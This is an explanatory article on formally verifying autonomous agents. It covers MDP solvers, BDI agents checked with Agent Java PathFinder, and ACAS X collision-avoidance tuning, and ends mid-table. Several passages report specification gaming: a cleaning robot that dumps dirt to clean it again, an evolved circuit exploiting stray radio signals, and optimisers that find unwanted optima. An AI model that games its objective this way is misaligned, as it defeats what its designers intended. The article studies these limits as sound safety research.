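# What Verification Can Guarantee About Autonomous Agents and the Utility Functions They Maximise

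## What a proof about an agent says, and what a utility function adds

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Chip makers use it on processor designs, and researchers have used it to build the C compiler CompCert and the operating-system kernel seL4. A proof covers every possible input, whereas tests cover a finite list. *Intent Formalization* (2026) draws this contrast and argues that precisely stated requirements are now what is scarce.

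Computer scientists have also applied verification to autonomous agents, systems that repeatedly receive observations and choose actions, such as a collision-avoidance unit in an aircraft or a program that steers a robot. Many of these agents maximise a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome or history. A proof can establish that such an agent meets its stated requirement under stated assumptions, but not that people would still endorse the requirement or the utility function after seeing its consequences.

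### Agents, rewards and policies

A policy is a rule that fixes which action an agent takes in each situation. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) adapts a general definition from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, in which the situation is the agent's whole history of actions and observations. The standard model in AI, the Markov decision process (MDP), is narrower. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function that scores single steps. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

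Utility belongs to whole histories, so the rewards r₁, r₂, r₃, … in a history must be combined into one number. The usual formula is the discounted sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with a discount factor γ of at least 0 and less than 1. The series 1 + γ + γ² + … adds up to 1/(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.8 even an infinite history has a utility of at most five times the largest single reward. Infinite histories can then be compared. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected utility from every state.

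The textbook chapter *Decision Processes* gives an example small enough to work by hand. Each weekend, Sam is either healthy or sick and chooses whether to party or rest.

| State | Action | Reward | Chance of being healthy next weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| healthy | relax | 7 | 0.95 |
| healthy | party | 10 | 0.7 |
| sick | relax | 0 | 0.5 |
| sick | party | 2 | 0.1 |

The value iteration algorithm finds the optimum. It starts with a value of zero for both states. In each round it replaces a state's value with the best available total of immediate reward plus discounted expected value of the next state. With γ = 0.8, the values for healthy and sick are 10 and 2 after one round, 16.08 and 4.8 after two, and eventually settle at 35.71 and 23.81. At those values, partying while healthy is worth 35.71 and relaxing 35.10, while relaxing when sick is worth 23.81 and partying 22.0. The optimal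 policy is therefore to party when healthy and relax when sick.

Under that policy, Sam has a 30% risk of becoming ill each healthy weekend. In the long run, Sam is sick for three weekends in eight, compared with one in eleven when always relaxing. The policy is also only narrowly optimal. If the reward for partying while healthy fell from 10 to 9, relaxing would be optimal in both states.

Small changes to a reward can also change which policy is optimal. *Making Complex Decisions*, another textbook chapter, describes a robot on a small grid with one exit worth +1 and another worth −1, where every other square yields the same reward per step and the robot sometimes slips sideways. At −0.04 per step, the optimal policy is to take the long way round to the good exit, to avoid slipping into the bad one. Between −0.4278 and −0.0850, it is to take the shortcut and accept that risk. Below −1.6284,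 it is to head for the nearest exit, even if that is the bad one. At any positive reward, it is to avoid both exits and collect reward forever. A correct solver returns whichever policy is optimal for the reward it is given.

### Model checking and theorem proving

Most proofs in this field come from one of two techniques. In model checking, an engineer models the system as a set of states and transitions, and writes the property to be checked in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". A typical property for a lift is "always, if the lift is moving, the doors are closed". A program then explores every state the model can reach, and either finds no violation or returns a path that leads to one. For Sam, the property "always healthy" fails, and the program returns the path healthy, party, sick. Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM and Storm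 can also compute how likely a violation is.

Once the model and the property exist, model checking runs largely without human help. It is limited by the number of possible states, which doubles with each yes-or-no variable, so thirty variables give more than a billion states. Symbolic methods handle many states in one operation, which raises the limit but does not remove it. The result applies only to the model, so somebody still has to show that the running system behaves as the model does.

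Theorem proving deduces results from axioms. A person supplies the main steps of an argument, software fills in the small ones, and a computer checks the whole chain. *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes* (Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, 2022) uses the prover Isabelle/HOL, in which every theorem has to pass through a small kernel that implements the rules of the logic. A bug in the tools around the kernel can cause a proof to be rejected but cannot get a false theorem accepted, so users need to trust only the kernel. Provers can also reason by induction, which lets one proof cover infinitely many cases. *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) says that provers scale to larger systems than model checkers can, but that their proofs are so unwieldy that people struggle to explore or summarise them.

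Schäffeler and Abdulaziz proved that value iteration and several faster variants work on every finite MDP. The core of the argument is that one round of value iteration shrinks the distance between any two sets of value estimates by at least the factor γ. Exactly one set of values therefore stays unchanged after a round, this set is the optimal one, and repeated rounds approach it from any starting point. The algorithm can stop once the distance between successive estimates falls below ε(1 − γ)/2γ, because the policy is then within ε of optimal. At their benchmark settings, γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.05, this threshold is about 0.0013. The development, about 13,000 lines long, exposed a gap in a standard textbook's proof for one of the faster variants, whose last step they had to change before they could prove the guarantee.

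The guarantee has limits that are typical of such proofs. It holds only for exact fractions, which grow longer and slower to handle with every round. With ordinary floating-point arithmetic, rounding errors can build up, so the guarantee no longer applies. The researchers therefore had a fast unverified program do most of the computation and the verified one carry out the last round exactly. An unverified wrapper also reads the problem file, so if it misread one of Sam's rewards, the verified program would solve the wrong problem. *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (2024) later extended the approach to factored MDPs, which describe a state by the values of several variables and so can represent much larger problems.

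### The form of the theorem

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, give the general shape of a verification theorem about an agent:

> if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ.

Here φ is the environment assumption, a condition on the world that we assume without proving, and ψ is the specification. Sam's table of probabilities is an example of φ, and "The risk of falling sick after a healthy weekend never exceeds 10%" would be an example of ψ.

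A verified agent can perform badly because φ is false. Suppose a party actually leaves Sam healthy with probability 0.5, rather than the 0.7 in the table. The computed policy is then worth 30 from the healthy state, while always relaxing is worth 32.81. The proof still shows that the policy is optimal for the table, but the policy is not optimal for Sam. Ordinary software runs on a fixed and known machine, whereas a robot's designer knows only part of the robot's surroundings. Russell and colleagues regard this as perhaps the most salient difference between verifying ordinary software and verifying agents.

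A proof can rest on false assumptions even about a known machine. *DafnyCert* (2026) reports that CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor placed no limit on the width of an immediate field, the slot in an instruction that holds a constant. *DafnyCert* lists this among specification bugs, but the compiler's proof assumes the processor model, so the error is in φ. One way to reduce this problem is to prove only that an agent acts correctly given what it believes. This avoids modelling the real environment, but the guarantee then depends more on ψ.

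The other way to disappoint is for ψ to be the wrong requirement. Russell and colleagues offer a vacuum cleaner whose instruction is to clean up as much dirt as possible, and which dumps its dirt in order to clean it up again. They add that in software verification writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code, and later evidence bears them out:

- In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI coding agents wrote security software together with its proofs. One routine, from the encryption scheme FrodoKEM, packed two bits into each coefficient, which is right for the smallest parameter set and wrong for the larger ones. It passed every proof obligation. Only tests against known answers for the larger sets exposed the defect.
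- *MutDafny* (2025) cites a study by Fonseca and colleagues that found 16 faults in three formally verified distributed systems. In one of these systems, according to *DafnyCert*, the researchers could switch off the detection of duplicate requests with a small patch, and the program still verified.
- *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) used AI agents to audit a benchmark for verified code and flagged 80 of its 161 reference specifications as faulty. An automated flag is weaker evidence than a confirmed bug, but the specifications in question were supposed to be the answer key.

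Russell and colleagues say there is no straightforward way to prove that ψ is the right requirement, because nobody has formally defined "desirable" separately from ψ. If somebody wrote such a definition, D, and proved that ψ implies D, the proof would be sound and perhaps useful, since D might be shorter and easier to inspect. But D would then be the specification, and someone would still have to compare it with what people want.

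Tools can find some faults short of that. *MutDafny* plants errors in a verified program and checks whether it still verifies. If deleting a block of code makes a function always return an empty list and the program still verifies, the specification was too weak. This catches requirements that permit too much, but it would miss one that precisely specifies the wrong behaviour, such as two bits per coefficient.

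Engineers call checking a system against ψ "verification" and checking ψ against what people want "validation". Russell and colleagues phrase these as "Did I build the system right?" and "Did I build the right system?" Usage varies. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of 262 papers on AI agents, uses "validation" for nearly all evidence that an agent's conduct stays acceptable over time, including evidence that would count as verification under the definition above.

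### What a utility function adds

A utility function is also a specification, but while the requirement ψ sorts behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable, a utility function ranks everything, and the agent searches for whatever ranks highest. In an ordinary program, a gap in the specification does harm only if the program happens to do something the specification should have ruled out. When an agent maximises a utility function, the highest score may lie in the gap, and a better optimiser is then more likely to reach it. The result is an unwanted optimum, an outcome or policy that scores highest but that the function's designers did not want.

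*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a case from hardware design. Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a search that breeds and selects candidate designs, to make an oscillator. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio and amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. The scoring did not rule this out. A simulation of the board with only the features that seemed relevant would not have allowed this solution, so a proof about that simulation would also have missed it.

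For an agent that maximises, then, "is it verified?" breaks up into three questions:

1. Does the program compute the optimum of the stated utility function? Schäffeler and Abdulaziz settled this for their solvers on all finite MDPs.
2. Does that optimum satisfy ψ? For Sam, with ψ a 10% cap on the risk of illness, it does not. The optimal policy runs a risk of 30%, and a correct solver returns it all the same.
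3. Is ψ what people want? Perhaps Sam would accept a higher risk for one particular party, or minds long illnesses much more than short ones. No calculation on the table can decide that.

A good answer to one of these questions is no evidence of a good answer to the next. If the utility function has an unwanted optimum, proving the solver correct rules out any bug that might have kept the agent from reaching it.

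### One system or many

Results about agents also differ in what they range over. A particular result fixes one agent A₀, built to maximise one utility function U₀:

> for every environment e: if φ(e), then ψ(A₀, e).

The environment varies here and nothing else does. Change the agent's code or its utility function and the proof lapses until somebody redoes it. A class result lets the agent or the utility function vary as well. If A(U) is an agent that is optimal for U, one common form is:

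> for every utility function U in a class C, and every environment e: if φ(e), then ψ(A(U), e).

Some class results hold for most U rather than every U, so they need a way to measure how much of the class a set of utility functions takes up. Others are negative. Jilk proves that no general procedure can check every agent, but this does not rule out a proof by hand about a particular one.

The solver theorem is itself a class result. For every finite MDP and every ε above zero, the returned policy is within ε of optimal. The theorem covers Sam's table with a 10 in it, the same table with a 9, and the grid where the robot never leaves, so it cannot show whether a reward is a good one. A guarantee that holds for every reward function must either be relative to the reward, as optimality is, or concern something that is true regardless of the reward.

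In their agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, Soares and Fallenstein explain why they study classes of agents rather than particular machines. Nobody has a working design for a smarter-than-human system, so most of the work of making one safe cannot begin. But researchers can already study problems "faced by almost any sufficiently advanced AI system", and that research should stay useful whether such systems arrive in ten years or in a hundred. Soares and Fallenstein compare this to chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of moves, and although nobody could build the full tree, his description explained what a practical chess program was approximating. The Future of Life Institute likewise holds that researchers can learn the upper and lower limits of a class of agents without knowing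 how any of them works inside. Soares and Fallenstein leave out program verification, which they call "absolutely crucial", mainly because an active community already works on it.

The argument is reasonable, but a class theorem applies to a real machine only if the machine belongs to the class. For a trained system, which has no utility function written down anywhere, showing that it belongs may be as hard as proving something about it directly.

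## Model checking the decisions of a rule-based agent

If a requirement concerns only how an agent acts on its beliefs, a proof does not need a detailed model of the world. Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and several colleagues, then at the University of Liverpool, built a research programme on this idea. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) introduces the method, and *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) applies it to rescue robots, satellites and cars. The agents are programs written by hand as sets of rules, and each result is about one such program.

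### How the agent works

Fisher and colleagues assume a system with three layers, from bottom to top: hardware such as sensors and motors, ordinary controllers that handle continuous movement, and an agent that makes occasional high-level choices. In an unmanned aircraft, for instance, the autopilot can fly to a destination by itself, and the agent is needed only when the destination changes or a fault occurs. Fisher and colleagues concentrate on the agent because engineers already have ways to test hardware and analyse controllers.

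The agent follows the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which programmers borrowed from philosophy. In the program, a belief is an entry stored as fact, though it may be wrong. A desire is a long-term goal, and an intention is a goal the program is pursuing now.

The programmer supplies the plans. Each plan has a trigger (such as a new goal or belief), a guard that lists conditions on the current beliefs, and a body that lists steps to carry out. In one example from Fisher and colleagues, the trigger is the goal "eat", and the guard is that the agent believes it has money and no food. The body is to go to the shop, buy food, go home, eat, and add the belief that it has eaten.

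The group writes its agents in a BDI language called Gwendolen. A Gwendolen program runs in a repeated reasoning cycle:

1. Add beliefs that come from the sensors, and process messages from other agents.
2. Select an intention to work on.
3. Select a plan whose trigger and guard fit.
4. Carry out steps from the plan's body, which can change beliefs, set new goals or send commands to the controllers.

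Sensors produce measurements, such as a fuel pressure of 65.3, while the plans refer to facts, such as "a thruster is broken". In the satellites and cars, a separate program called the abstraction engine translates between them. This makes an exhaustive search possible, because a few true-or-false facts have a limited number of combinations, while the possible measurements are practically unlimited.

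### How the model checker covers every input

Java PathFinder is a model checker that runs a Java program itself on a modified virtual machine, so it needs no separate model of the program. Wherever the run could have gone differently, the machine records the point and later returns to try the other option. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) extends the tool to agents, which was possible because the interpreter for Gwendolen is a Java program. AJPF can also look up an agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and actions. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) point out in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* that AJPF checks the same code that the agent will run in operation.

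During a check, a random generator replaces the environment. Each time the agent acts, the generator supplies an arbitrary selection of the facts the agent could receive. AJPF treats every random choice as a branch and follows all of them, so it covers every combination of facts in every order. Some combinations make little physical sense, such as a driver braking and accelerating at once, but a faulty sensor could report that. In the scheme "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ", φ is now very weak. It limits which facts can arrive and lets them change only when the agent acts.

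The established alternative is to verify the agent and its surroundings together as a hybrid automaton, a state machine in which differential equations govern what happens within each state. Dennis and colleagues object that the tools for this handle complicated decisions poorly, because they usually have to treat the whole system as one unit. They also object that the assumptions about the world are built so deeply into the model that users of the result may never notice them.

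The requirement changes as well. A conventional safety property has the form

> □¬bad

where □ means "at every future moment". Dennis and colleagues replace it with

> □B¬bad

where B means "the agent believes". Read strictly, the new formula requires the agent to believe at every moment that nothing bad is happening. Dennis and colleagues paraphrase it more weakly: the agent never believes that something bad happens. Requirements on choices follow the same pattern. For Fisher and colleagues, an agent that believes a goal will eventually lead to something bad must never adopt that goal as an intention.

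Dennis, in a later overview that is also called *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, gives an agent small enough to check by hand. It has two plans:

- If you believe there is an obstacle, stop.
- If you believe there is a path, follow it.

The requirement is that if the agent believes there is an obstacle, it will try to stop. With ◊ for "at some future moment" and A for "the agent takes the action", this becomes

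> □(B obstacle ⇒ ◊A stop).

There are two facts and therefore four cases. The outcome depends on which plan has priority when both apply.

| Facts received | If the stop plan has priority | If the path plan has priority |
|---|---|---|
| neither | no action | no action |
| obstacle only | stop | stop |
| path only | follow | follow |
| obstacle and path | stop | follow |

The requirement applies only in the two cases with an obstacle. If the stop plan has priority, the agent meets the requirement in both. If the path plan has priority, the agent keeps following the path while both facts hold, and AJPF would return that run as a counterexample. A programmer who tested obstacles and paths separately would have missed this error. According to Dennis, most errors the method finds are of this kind, where the program has the wrong priority or behaviour when several events happen at once.

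### What the group checked and found

Dennis and colleagues begin with a robot that searches a three-by-three grid for an earthquake survivor. They verified that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found a human or that the area is empty. They also verified that if the robot never believes it has detected a human, it eventually believes it has visited every square.

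Neither property implies that the robot finds anyone. To prove that it does, Dennis and colleagues added three assumptions: the sensors are accurate, the motors work, and the human stays in one square. A theorem prover then automatically derived that the robot eventually finds the human. If the human can move, the proof fails, since the two might never be in the same square at the same time. The assumptions are explicit in the theorem, so readers can dispute them.

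The satellites were a harder test, because engineers had written the code for another project without verification in mind. Each satellite had thrusters on three axes, with two fuel lines per thruster so that the agent could switch lines after a rupture. The developers had already tested the program in simulation, where a "gremlin" agent introduced hardware failures, and on physical test satellites, which they pushed off course by hand. Dennis and colleagues then ran AJPF on a dual-core laptop. These are some of their results:

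| Property | Thrusters that may fail | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The satellite eventually believes it is holding its position | none | 33 | 10 s |
| It eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | x, y and z | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| It eventually believes it is holding its position, if repairs work | x only | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| The lead satellite eventually believes that all four others are in line | none | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
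| The lead satellite never believes it has given one satellite two positions | none | 1,563 | 10 min 53 s |
| Whenever the lead satellite believes the others form a square, it later believes they form a line | none | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

Most of these properties depend on stated assumptions, for instance that a satellite will receive a route if it asks for one. The state counts are tiny by the standards of model checking, but the run times are long because AJPF executes real code to produce each new state. The counts also grow quickly. Allowing any of the three thrusters to fail raised the number of states from 33 to 16,609, and the property about repairs was too large to check for more than one thruster. To make checks more efficient, Dennis, Fisher and Webster (2013) extended AJPF to export its models to other model checkers, including Spin and the probabilistic checker PRISM.

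The checks found errors that testing had missed. The agent had no suitable plan for some rapid sequences of events, such as news of a broken thruster after it had aborted a manoeuvre, or a second failure of a thruster it had just repaired. The programmers added plans for these cases. Fisher and colleagues describe another bug from the satellite work, in which a satellite recovering from a fuel leak could try to go to two places at once if it received a request to move elsewhere.

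The third application, a cruise control, builds on a proof by Loos and colleagues about the motion of cars. They had used the theorem prover KeYmaera to show that cars do not collide if each one accelerates only when a formula for the safe distance holds. The formula allows for reaction time and for hard braking by the car in front. The agent from Dennis and colleagues has further aims, such as driving at the speed limit and, in a version with several lanes, returning to the left lane after overtaking. AJPF showed that these aims never override the safety rule:

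> □(A accelerate ⇒ B safe).

The proof by Loos and colleagues requires the distance to be safe, whereas this formula requires only that the agent believes it is safe. To connect the two, Dennis and colleagues assume that the system correctly calculates whether the distance is safe.

Fisher and colleagues also report on an agent for an unmanned aircraft. It had to satisfy three of Britain's Rules of the Air, the regulations that pilots follow. An aircraft must turn right if another approaches head-on, must make its turns to the left near an aerodrome unless told otherwise, and must not taxi without permission. The researchers translated each rule into a formula about the agent's beliefs and verified all three. The head-on formula requires the agent to believe that its direction is to the right, while the aerodrome formula forbids this belief during a navigation turn. Both formulas can therefore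 hold only if the agent never believes that it is in both situations at once, unless someone has told it to turn otherwise. Fisher and colleagues mention that such work can expose inconsistencies in the rules. A model checker cannot decide which rule should take precedence, because that is a matter of validation.

### Jilk's objection

Dennis and colleagues say that their guarantees are "about the autonomous system's decisions, not about its external effects". If a survivor lies under rubble that the sensors cannot penetrate, the rescue robot may leave without finding anyone and still be correct in their sense.

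Fisher and colleagues defend this limit on two grounds. First, nobody has a perfect model of the world, so nobody can be certain what an action will lead to. Second, people judge one another in a similar way. They consider a person to have acted safely if that person took account of the information they had and competently chose the safest option they could see. Safety arguments for aircraft usually assume that the pilot will try to keep the aircraft safe. With a BDI agent, engineers can check that assumption. They can also distinguish an agent that knowingly chose a dangerous option from one that had a false belief.

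Explicit beliefs and plans also help inspectors. Luckcuck and colleagues propose a rover for a nuclear waste store that could answer questions such as "why can't you go to Waypoint X?" The rover would run the instruction through its reasoning without moving, then report which rule blocked it.

Fisher and colleagues' comparison of agents with people supports a weaker conclusion than they want, because we blame drivers for failing to look as well as for making bad decisions. They list the accuracy of an agent's beliefs as a separate thing to analyse, but their method does not cover it.

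Jilk thinks this leaves out the hard part. He imagines a system with a small decision component whose only outputs are G for "choose a good action" and B for "choose a bad action". The developers make this component output G every time, and they can easily prove that it does. They now have an agent with provably good intentions, but the proof does not cover the rest of the system, which determines what actually happens.

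Jilk accepts that the method of Fisher and colleagues is not as empty as this, since their agents choose between real options and their proofs can fail. But he argues that the method is tractable only because it works with abstract symbols and leaves perception and execution to components outside the proof. The two-plan robot illustrates his point. Without its obstacle sensor, it would never believe there was an obstacle, so it would satisfy □(B obstacle ⇒ ◊A stop) without ever stopping.

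He also doubts that the symbols can mean what people want them to mean. To implement the rule "never kill a human", a programmer has to spell out what counts as killing, perhaps as a list of weapons and poisons, and no such list is complete. If the rule is instead "do not cause a human's death", the programmer still has to define "cause".

Jilk is right about what the proofs cover, but Fisher and colleagues had already made the same point. Jilk and Fisher's group disagree about how much a proof about decisions is worth, which depends on the setting. Jilk concedes that the approach can be useful for systems in "a narrow and regulated domain", and every application that Fisher's group reports is narrow. His criticism is aimed at general AI, which has to work in any environment.

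There is some evidence that faults in robots often do not depend on fine physical detail. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2020) cites a study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues of a robot that showed 33 bugs in a field test, all but one of which could be reproduced in a crude simulation. The study covered a single robot and used simulation rather than proof, but it suggests that a coarse model of the world can be enough to find many errors.

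### Checking the assumptions and joining the proofs

Later work by the group partly answers the objection, in part by examining assumptions about the environment. The cruise control can receive four facts: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. Each can be present or absent at every step, which gives 16 combinations. Dennis describes checking, across all 16, that once the car has believed it is safe, it will always later believe either that it is safe or that it is braking. This took 4,906 states and 32 minutes 17 seconds. When the researchers assumed that drivers never press both pedals and accelerate only when it is safe, the same check took 1,677 states and 8 minutes 22 seconds.

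Real drivers may break these assumptions, so the researchers wrote them in a formal notation. From this notation, software can generate both the restricted environment for AJPF and a monitor that watches events while the car is running. To test the monitor, they removed the part of the program that overrides a driver who accelerates dangerously. The altered program still passed the check, because the restricted environment contained no such drivers. In a motorway simulation, they let the driver accelerate at any time, and the monitor reported that an assumption had failed.

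A system needs some response to such a warning, and Dennis lists handing control to a person or entering a fail-safe mode as options. The monitor can also miss some sensor errors, because it only checks whether the events it observes fit the patterns that the assumptions allow. If a sensor fails to detect the car in front and the agent receives "safe" as a result, the pattern is permitted and the monitor gives no warning.

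The other part of the reply is to verify the remaining components with whatever tools suit them and combine the results. Dennis gives the example of a vehicle platoon, a line of cars that each automatically follow the one ahead. AJPF established that a car never starts to join the platoon if it never believes that the leader has agreed. UppAal, a model checker for systems with timing, established that if a car receives the leader's agreement, a car in the platoon has already increased its distance from the car ahead. Dennis concludes that no car starts to join before there is a space for it. This conclusion also requires that a car has received the leader's agreement whenever it believes it has.

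The researchers wrote a contract for each component of a search-and-rescue rover, stating what the component assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. They then combined the contracts using logical rules and proved that if every available route is longer than the battery allows, the rover will eventually adopt a plan to go to its charger, unless no route to the charger exists. The proof used AJPF for the two agents and Event-B, another formal method, for the route planner. Dennis acknowledges that although the contract for the agent that chooses goals covers all positions, the AJPF proof behind it covers only the positions that the researchers put into the test environment.

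These proofs extend the guarantee to route planning, communication and timing. The guarantee is still weakest for perception. Dennis refers to separate tools for analysing image classifiers and says that a true verification of an autonomous system has to include every software component.

### Recent systems

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) give a BDI agent a more modest role. Their robot inspects a nuclear facility using ordinary, unverified navigation software. A Gwendolen agent supervises the robot, much as a shield supervises a learning agent, and enforces one requirement, that the robot stop immediately if it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. They wrote the requirement in structured English, translated it into temporal logic with a software tool, and checked the agent with AJPF. They verified the connection between the agent and the robot in Dafny, a programming language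 with a built-in verifier, and tested the whole system in simulation and in a laboratory.

Benjumea and colleagues exclude low-level sensor processing, the communication software and the overall safety of the robot from their claim. An advantage of their design is that the navigation software can be as complicated as its developers like, because the proof covers only a small program that can stop the robot. But the proof does not show that 5 cm is enough distance to stop. If a robot needed 10 cm to brake, its agent could satisfy the requirement and the robot would still hit the obstacle.

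Other researchers test BDI agents without proving anything about them. *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026) places groups of agents in a simulation that advances from event to event, and *An Extended BDI Case Study Toward Campus Mail Delivery* applies the BDI language Jason to a mail-delivery robot. A simulation can include more of the agents' environment than AJPF can handle, but it covers only the runs actually performed.

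Researchers have also applied model checking to agents built on large language models (LLMs), whose choices do not come from readable plans. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes systems that embed the LLM in a state model as a "non-deterministic oracle", a component whose answer the checker does not try to predict. AJPF treats the outside world the same way. If the checker considers every possible answer, the result holds whatever the LLM produces. But the result then depends entirely on the rules around the LLM, and is not evidence that the LLM chooses well.

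### What the verifier is spared

Gwendolen agents usually have no utility function. They choose a plan whose trigger matches the current event and whose guard is true, without comparing it with every other possible course of action. The verifier therefore only has to show that the program satisfies ψ, not that it computes an optimum or that the optimum satisfies ψ.

A gap in the requirement is also less dangerous with a rule-based agent. Jilk warns that an agent that gains reward by killing a human will find a method its rules do not forbid, but this applies to agents that search for the highest reward. A rescue robot with plans for moving, looking and sending messages has no reason to look for a loophole and cannot invent a plan to exploit one. It can still do harm through a bad plan or an unforeseen combination of plans, and an exhaustive check is well suited to finding these. It is still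 just as hard to settle whether ψ is the right requirement.

The programmer has to foresee what the agent will need. The satellites had no plan for a thruster that failed twice until model checking revealed the omission. An agent that could learn or devise plans would need less foresight, but a proof about the old set of plans would not cover the new ones. Fisher and colleagues leave planning and learning to future work.

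They also want to include probability. At present, an agent either believes that an option leads to something bad or does not, but in many real situations every option carries some risk. They propose requiring that the agent never choose a course of action it believes is more likely to end badly than its alternatives, with some allowance for how serious each bad outcome is. To meet this requirement, an agent would have to rank its options by the probability and severity of their outcomes, which is very close to maximising expected utility.

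## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving properties of an optimised controller

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) tells a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It picks the advice with the lowest expected cost, which accounts for the probability and severity of each possible outcome. This is equivalent to maximising expected utility, where utility is the negative of cost. The designers of ACAS X chose the costs, and several research groups then tried to prove properties of the resulting advice.

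The older Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes its failure over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. TCAS instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew descended because an air traffic controller had told them to. TCAS did not reverse its advice to the second crew, and the aircraft collided. The rules are also slow to change. According to *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013), version 7.1 of TCAS took nearly six years despite containing few changes. Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at MIT, therefore designed a replacement for the US Federal Aviation Administration in which a computer derives the advice from a model and a list of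 penalties.

### From costs to a table of advice

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, modelled an encounter with one other aircraft, the intruder, as a Markov decision process. The simplest version has five state variables:

| Variable | Values in the model | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder's altitude relative to the pilot's own aircraft | −1,000 to 1,000 ft, in steps of 100 | 21 |
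| Own vertical speed | −2,500 to 2,500 ft/min, in steps of 250 | 21 |
| Intruder's vertical speed | −2,500 to 2,500 ft/min, in steps of 250 | 21 |
| Time until the aircraft pass each other | 0 to 40 s, in steps of 1 | 41 |
| Current advice, and seconds until the pilot responds to it | no advice, or one of six advisories with a countdown | 23 |

Multiplying these gives about 8.7 million states. Every second, the system either declares "clear of conflict" or advises a climb or descent of at least 1,500 ft/min. It can later strengthen the advice to 2,500 ft/min or reverse its direction. When a pilot is not following advice, the modelled aircraft accelerates up and down at random.

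The event to avoid is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos gave it a cost of 1. A first alert costs 0.01, strengthening the advice costs 0.009, and reversing it costs 0.01. Each second without an alert earns a reward of 0.0001. They chose these numbers "somewhat arbitrarily", but set the cost of an alert low relative to that of a near-collision. Only the ratios between the numbers affect the advice. With these costs, a first alert is worth giving if it lowers the chance of a near-collision by more than about one percentage point.

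The computation, called dynamic programming, runs backwards from the moment the aircraft pass. At that moment a state costs 1 if the altitudes differ by less than 100 ft, and 0 otherwise. For a state k seconds earlier, the lowest expected cost is

> J_k(s) = min over a of [ C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J_{k−1}(s′) ],

where C(s, a) is the immediate cost of advice a, and the sum is the average cost of the states that could follow one second later. This is the value iteration from Sam's example, with costs in place of rewards. It needs no discount factor, because every encounter ends within 40 seconds. One processor core filled the whole table in under a minute.

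In flight, the system looks up the cost of each option, interpolating between grid points, and chooses the option with the lowest cost. At one moment in a simulated encounter, it advised a descent because the expected cost was 0.012, compared with 0.013 for giving no advice and 0.020 for advising a climb.

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos compared the table with TCAS in a million simulated head-on encounters designed to be dangerous. There were 3 near-collisions with the table and 169 with TCAS, although TCAS gave alerts in more of the encounters. The simulation used the same model of aircraft motion as the optimisation, which favours the table, but the table also did better in a simulation built from nine months of radar data.

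The table gave no alerts in the last five seconds before the aircraft passed each other. The model assumed that every pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond, so a later alert would incur a penalty of 0.01 and achieve nothing. Some real pilots respond faster, so the missing alerts result from a false assumption about the environment rather than a badly chosen penalty. They return once the model gives faster responses some probability.

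The designers could also vary the penalty for an alert between 0 and 1 and plot the results as a curve, with few alerts at one end and few near-collisions at the other. Every point on that curve is optimal for the penalty that produced it, so choosing among the points is a matter of validation.

### How the designers found unwanted behaviour

Holland and colleagues describe how the team adjusted the costs over fifteen months and produced nine versions of the table. The team replayed more than 100,000 encounters recorded in American airspace and simulated millions more. They judged each version by measures such as collision risk and the numbers of alerts and reversals, and required it to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure. They also inspected hundreds of encounters by hand. When a version fell short, they looked for the responsible costs, changed them or added new ones, and computed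 another table.

The first version reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds, which would have given a pilot a string of contradictory instructions, and still failed to resolve the conflict. These reversals were unwanted but optimal, since the table gave the advice with the lowest expected penalty at every step. With a penalty of 0.01 per reversal, as in the 2011 design, it is worth reversing whenever that lowers the chance of a near-collision by slightly more than one percentage point, however often the advice has already changed.

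Holland and colleagues report these corrections:

| Early behaviour | Change | Final version compared with TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS | A higher cost for the first reversal and an infinite cost for any further one | About two-thirds fewer |
| More climb and descend advisories than TCAS, although fewer alerts overall | A higher cost for alerts, plus a cost that grows with the change in vertical speed the advice demands | 28% fewer |
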